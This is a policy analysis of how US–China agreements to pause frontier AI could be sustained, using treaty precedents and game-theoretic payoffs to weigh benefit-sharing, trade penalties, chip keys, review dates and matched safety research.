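The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful example of paying countries to comply. China and India stayed out at first because substitutes for the banned chemicals were expensive. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries would pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. The initial budget was $160 million over three years, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The protocol also restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out lost both the money and part of its market.

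The Fund met most of the four conditions. It paid for specific factories to convert or close, and some of its later grants came in instalments that depended on verified cuts. In 1999, for example, it approved $150 million to close China's production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) over about ten years. Equipment for making refrigerators without CFCs did not help anyone break the agreement.

The second condition was much easier to meet than it would be for AI. As companies developed cheaper substitutes, the opportunity cost of giving up CFCs fell, so the Fund had to cover a temporary cost rather than a growing one. Richer countries also benefited directly from every CFC factory that closed, because the ozone layer protects everyone. The protocol is good evidence that payments can bring reluctant countries into an agreement, but it provides little evidence about whether payments can keep them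 there as the forbidden activity becomes more valuable.

Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Fund had paid to close licensed factories, but those payments gave illegal producers no reason to stop. Emissions fell again after the discovery, when the Chinese government tightened enforcement. An AI agreement that rewarded a government for compliance could have the same weakness if none of the reward reached the companies or military agencies tempted to cheat.

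### Peaceful nuclear technology

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a closer parallel, because the activity it forbids has military value. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to exchange equipment and knowledge for that purpose. Nearly every state has joined. Of those that joined without nuclear weapons, only North Korea has later tested one. Alliances and the threat of sanctions explain much of this record, so it is hard to say how much the offer of civilian technology contributed.

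Help with civilian nuclear technology has sometimes made weapons easier to build. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor peacefully but took plutonium from it for its first nuclear test, in 1974. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and made this agreement before the treaty existed, but the case shows that a promise of peaceful use gives little protection if the supplier can't take the technology back. Supplier countries responded to the test by restricting exports of the equipment most useful for making bombs.

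Researchers disagree about how often civilian nuclear help leads to weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that had received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they also faced security threats. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller argues that political effects largely cancel the technical advantage a civilian programme provides. A civilian programme attracts attention that can expose a secret weapons programme, and a country that relies on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions. On Miller's account, sharing technology can deter the recipient from seeking weapons because the recipient comes to depend on that technology. AI that runs on a provider's servers would create that kind of dependence, while chips and downloadable models would create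 much less.

North Korea's 1994 agreement with the United States is the closest precedent for a paid pause. North Korea froze its production of plutonium in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern reactors. The freeze lasted eight years. But construction of the reactors fell far behind schedule, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, another way to make a bomb, while still receiving oil. After the United States confronted it in 2002, the oil deliveries stopped and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

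The payments may well have secured several years of restraint at the site inspectors could watch, where open cheating would have lost North Korea the oil. They did not deter work that inspectors couldn't see. The reactor delays also weakened North Korea's reason to wait, although it is unclear whether on-time delivery would have led to full compliance.

### Money and military advantage

Governments that want AI for military reasons may not be willing to restrain themselves in exchange for a share of AI income, because the money won't protect a state if its rival's models can disable its power grid and command networks.

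One reply is that the benefit can be worth less than the advantage, because a government weighing a breakout has to consider the chance that it will fail. In the earlier calculation for a decisive win, if a breakout has a 20% chance of success, the value of complying needs to rise by 10 for every 50 that the prize grows. If better monitoring cuts that chance to 5%, a rise of 2.5 is enough. But when a government thinks success is likely, or regards its rival's dominance as intolerable, the necessary benefit may be larger than anyone can provide.

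The parties could also offer each other security. Much of the value of a lead in AI comes from keeping the rival from having it, and verified restraint by both sides also keeps the rival from getting ahead. They could add defensive help, such as early warning of new diseases or fixes for flaws in widely used software. It would be safer to share the fixes but not the model that found the flaws, since the same model could be used to find flaws to attack.

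A state that gives up its own frontier programme may also want a say in the programme that replaces it. A joint laboratory could give each member a vote on which systems to build and how to use them. This vote is worth more to a rival than income because it limits what the other members can do with AI. However, the country that hosts the laboratory could seize a system that would give it a decisive advantage once the system was ready. Members might reduce this danger by dividing the chips needed to run the system between countries, so that the host could not run it alone.

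Ukraine inherited more than 1,500 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow still controlled their use. In 1994 it agreed to transfer them to Russia in return for fuel for its power stations, American money and assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. The fuel and the money arrived, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A government that considers trading away a military capability can expect to receive fuel, money or access to AI while it complies, but it has much less reason to trust a promise about how its rival will behave once it has given that capability up.

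## Penalties, review dates and other terms that limit defection

Benefit-sharing raises the value of complying. The parties to an agreement can also threaten a penalty, which lowers the value of defecting, or relax the limits before the temptation to break them grows too strong.

### A trade threat to reach a deal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the United States should be ready to threaten "trade throttling", or restrictions on trade with China. They argue that China will not agree to pace AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States needs a threat that would encourage a mutual deal.

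Chinese reactions to American talk of pacing fit their claim. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, he also asked for tighter chip controls to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. China's foreign ministry dismissed this as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*. The article argues that China is closing the gap in AI models and adding power stations much faster than the United States, so a slowdown now would hold it back just as its advantages begin to show. Qi (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who think both sides of the American debate want to contain China. On the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra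 Schaefer says China still takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

Gan's payoffs can illustrate how a trade threat could lead China to accept a pause it would otherwise refuse. Suppose China expects the less dangerous race described earlier, in which the chance of catastrophe is at most 15%. Racing would be worth 1.75 to China, and a pause that gave it half of the control over advanced AI would be worth 2.5, so it would sign. A pause that gave it only a quarter of the control would be worth 1.6, so it would refuse. If trade restrictions for staying out lowered the value of racing by 0.5, to 1.25, China would sign that pause too.

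But China would have little reason to keep that agreement. An undetected breakout is worth 3.6 to China. Even if a detected breakout led to the same trade restrictions, deterring China would require an 85% chance of catching one in time. If the pause gave China an equal share, a 47% chance would be enough. A threat can therefore get China to sign a worse deal, but that deal would need much better monitoring. (These calculations and the later ones with Gan's payoffs extend the model and do not appear in the paper.)

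### Whether Washington would carry out the threat

Recent experience gives China reason to doubt it. President Trump backed down in the 2025 trade war after China retaliated effectively, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. The Wire China's *The Chokepoint Race* (2025) reports that Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need, forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls. By the end of that year, the administration was holding back new sanctions for Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026).

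Restricting trade could also slow American AI. In NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution points out that American data centres use many Chinese components. McFaul estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. He also thinks China depends more on the world economy than the United States depends on China, so penalties from many countries at once would do the most damage.

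Still, the decision not to punish spying is weak evidence of what Washington would do about a breakout. Governments expect some espionage from each other. A breakout could harm the United States far more, and that harm grows with the value of AI, while the cost of cutting off trade stays roughly the same. The threat to cut off trade could therefore become more believable as AI becomes more valuable. But a trade penalty does not restore the punishing country's lost lead unless it makes the violator stop. Restarting its own AI programme at least gives that country a chance to recover its position.

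Trade penalties may not deter defection. The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?* argues that the two countries can bargain over tariffs and rare earths but not over AI capability, because both think it determines their relative power. A government that expected a decisive advantage from AI might accept almost any loss of trade.

If the value lost to restraint rises faster for the United States than for China, as the revenue figures and Parrack's estimate suggest, an agreement also needs a penalty for American defection. China could provide one by threatening to restrict rare earth exports. Goldstein and Salib propose an American threat, but an agreement in which each side could restrict the other's trade would deter both.

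### Scaling the penalty to the prize

A fixed penalty deters defection less as the prize grows. The table adds a penalty to Gan's baseline, with its higher risks of catastrophe, on the assumption that the penalty applies only to a country caught in time.

| Value of control, Z | Detection chance needed without a penalty | With a fixed penalty of 2 | Penalty that keeps the chance needed at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
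| 4 | 32% | 17% | 0 |
| 8 | 50% | 34% | 2.4 |
| 16 | 60% | 48% | 7.2 |
| 32 | 65% | 58% | 16.8 |

A penalty of 2 nearly halves the detection chance that the agreement needs when the prize is 4, but lowers it by only about a tenth when the prize is 32. To keep the required detection chance at 32%, the penalty has to rise by 0.6 for each increase of 1 in the prize.

A penalty can be smaller if it also applies to breakouts discovered late. If a violator is certain to be penalised eventually, a penalty of 2.1 deters a breakout for a prize of 8, even if nobody can detect the breakout in time. Trade restrictions are well suited to this because a country can impose them years after the violation, when restarting its own programme would no longer help. They lose this advantage if the breakout is decisive, because the winner may be able to ignore them. An impatient government will also give less weight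 to a penalty that is years away.

A penalty can grow with the value of AI if it takes away something that becomes more valuable as AI does. American chips are the obvious candidate because, according to 80,000 Hours, Chinese AI companies are short of them. When the United States restricted remote access to these chips in November 2026, an index of Chinese technology shares fell by 13% in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*.

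But Washington can't threaten to cut off access to chips that China has already lost. It would first have to restore some access as part of a deal, which would also help China prepare a breakout. Repeated restrictions might also make China more determined. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls make resources scarcer for Chinese AI companies and so give them more reason to follow the government's priorities.

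Trade penalties can also become less effective as countries find other partners. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* cites a Reuters report that American farmers were losing billions of dollars in soybean sales to China during stalled trade talks, while South American suppliers made those sales instead.

Shared control of chips could avoid some of these problems. Under some proposals, each party would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and could halt a violator's AI by withholding it. The violator would lose more as its AI became more valuable, and the punishing country would not have to give up its own trade. However, the keys would not stop a country from using hidden chips, and each party would worry that the others might withhold their keys during an unrelated crisis.

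False accusations limit how large a penalty can be. If monitors have a 5% chance of wrongly accusing a country that complies, that country loses an average of 0.36 from a penalty of 7.2. The agreement must then offer it more to make up for that loss, or restrict the penalty to violations that both sides can confirm.

The parties would also have to prepare penalties before they needed them. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Shapira that he expects a deadly AI accident to push Trump and Xi into direct talks. He thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He also thinks nobody can yet verify a Chinese halt with confidence. A deal made under these conditions would depend heavily on the enforcement tools that already existed.

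### Review dates and the right to leave

Parties to an agreement can also plan to loosen it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a limit on the computing power used for training should end. Finke expects the parties to raise the limit in steps, and calls a condition for raising it a relaxation condition. Finke also surveys existing treaties, including the main nuclear agreements and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and finds that none defines what would count as achieving its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave.

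Finke recommends a five-year agreement and a new organisation that would spend those years working out when faster development would be safe. The members would have to accept its conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end.

This schedule would ease the pressure to defect. In the earlier example of a strict freeze, the temptation exceeds the expected loss by the eighth anniversary. Suppose a review after five years raises the limit enough to return the temptation to its starting level. Even if the expected loss stays the same, it would then take nearly eight more years for the temptation to exceed it. But the review must leave members with something to lose by defecting, and the higher limit must be safe.

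Safety is hard to measure. Finke describes a test in which paid attackers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. None succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Companies would work hard to satisfy any condition that let them resume development, whether or not meeting it showed that AI was safe. A government that wanted to hold back its rivals might stage incidents to keep the limit in place.

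A date is much easier to verify than a safety condition, but it gives everyone time to prepare. Finke warns that if developers are confident the members won't renew the agreement, they can use its last months to get ready for a race. They would also know when to lobby governments against renewal.

The naval treaties between the world wars ended in a building race. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington Naval Treaty required, and it had already begun to design the largest battleships ever built. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and Britain started building two new battleships the next day. But the treaties had restrained battleship construction for well over a decade, so an agreement can achieve something even if a race follows its expiry.

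How much the members prepare depends on whether they expect renewal. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 2 more each year than a race, the discount factor is 0.8, and every five-year term has the same chance of renewal. With a temptation of 2, a state keeps the agreement in the fifth year if it thinks the chance of renewal is at least about 33%. If the temptation has grown to 4.1 by then, the state needs a chance of about 62%. A review therefore works best when the members settle most of the next term early.

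A planned restart can also make late cheating less useful. In the example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower that starts a secret programme in month 20 needs more than six months to catch up with the leader. If the pause ends in month 24, the leader resumes before that happens. With monitoring at the baseline price, a pause of up to about 26 months could therefore hold throughout, but the 36-month pause cannot. Cheating would still leave the follower closer to the leader when the race resumes, a smaller gain that the calculation leaves out.

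Renewing the pause on the same terms would not restore the original response window, because both countries would still have the chips they had added. A limit on chips would help more. If neither country added computing power, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up whenever it started, so the window would stop shrinking.

Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, mainly to protect them from a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre. If no outside country had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave the clause out.

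The notice period also changes what a member gains by leaving. If the member keeps to the limits until the notice runs out, its rivals have four months to prepare, and everyone starts racing together. The member then gets the payoff from a shared race (R) instead of the payoff from a secret breakout (T). In Gan's baseline, R is well below the payoff from mutual restraint (C), so open withdrawal doesn't tempt a country even when a secret breakout would. But if a rival needs six months to restart, the leaver gets a two-month head start. A longer notice period would remove that head start but leave the members exposed for longer to competitors outside the agreement.

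### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A tries to plan for the growing pressure to defect. As Gan summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited facilities, and the two countries make their research transparent.

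The countries would have six years to test their monitoring before the pause began. They would pause when AI was already as capable as their best scientists, so each country would have a lot to gain by complying and could keep finding new uses for that AI for years. Transparent research would make it harder for either country to build a secret lead in training methods.

However, the pause would begin when the next step was probably the most valuable and perhaps close. RAND's repeated model suggests that this is when an agreement is hardest to keep. Transparency could make it even harder to keep if it helped the follower catch up, because nearly equal rivals have less time to respond to a breakout.

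In Gan's model, if computing power doubled every six months throughout the five-year pause, each country would have about 1,000 times as much by the end. A follower that broke out in the last months would need only about five weeks to catch up. For the agreement to hold until the restart, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes, and the leader would have to respond almost immediately. The low hardware cost in the published summary of Plan A makes that monitoring cost plausible, but responding within five weeks looks much harder. Plan A would be far more stable if the inspectors who count the chips also enforced a limit on the number of chips.

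### Matched safety research

In Gan's baseline, the follower's knowledge of AI safety grows half as fast as the leader's. After a year of full safety research, the danger from an AI system of a given capability falls to 36% of its original level for the leader but only to 60% for the follower. After two years, the figures are 13% and 36%. An agreement that commits the follower to match the leader's research would remove this difference.

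Both countries gain from safer systems because an AI catastrophe in either would harm both. The follower is less likely to destroy itself, and the leader is less exposed to the follower's mistakes. Unlike stronger hacking models, safer systems don't benefit one country at the other's expense.

Gan finds a later end date with verified matched research, month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because the value of complying rises from 2.5 to about 2.6 while a breakout is still worth 3.2. This lowers the temptation to break out from 0.7 to 0.6 and the required chance of detection from 32% to 27%. Each country also gains more from avoiding a race and is willing to pay more for monitoring. The critical response window shrinks from 6.89 months to 5.43.

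Shared research could also make it safer for one party to break the agreement and develop AI alone. The parties could reduce this risk by releasing findings gradually to members that pass inspections, and by concentrating on research that makes permitted systems safer. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* proposes that the two governments share AI research as part of their official dialogue. This could show whether they can exchange useful work before a pause depends on it.

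### Detection, punishment and the gap between the parties

These terms rely on different assumptions, so they would fail in different circumstances.

| Term | When monitors must find a violation | What the other party must be willing to do | Effect of the gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade penalty | Late discovery can be enough | Damage its own economy | Works best against the party that depends more on trade |
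| Withholding chips or keys | Before the violator can do without them | Cut off the violator's AI | With chips, mainly favours the leading supplier |
| Review date | Before a cheater can catch up or the pause ends | Agree to a new term or restart on time | Works poorly if one party expects to be much stronger later |
| Notice of withdrawal | During the notice period | Restart before it ends | Gives a leader more room for a slow restart |
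| Matched safety research | In time to answer a breakout, plus checks on the research | Restart its own programme | Helps most when the follower is behind on safety |

A trade penalty can make up for slow detection if rivals can catch up after a breakout. If a breakout could be decisive, the parties need terms that work before it succeeds, such as limits on chips or a key that can shut the chips down. A review date does little to restrain a government that believes it is months away from a decisive advantage, because that government won't wait for the next meeting.

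A wide gap between the United States and China in AI could reduce the need for an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could regulate AI on its own and probably keep its lead, since Chinese companies would have less American work to copy. The United States could then demand strict inspections and walk away if China refused, without racing at full speed. If the gap closed, the United States would lose that option and depend much more on China's willingness to comply.
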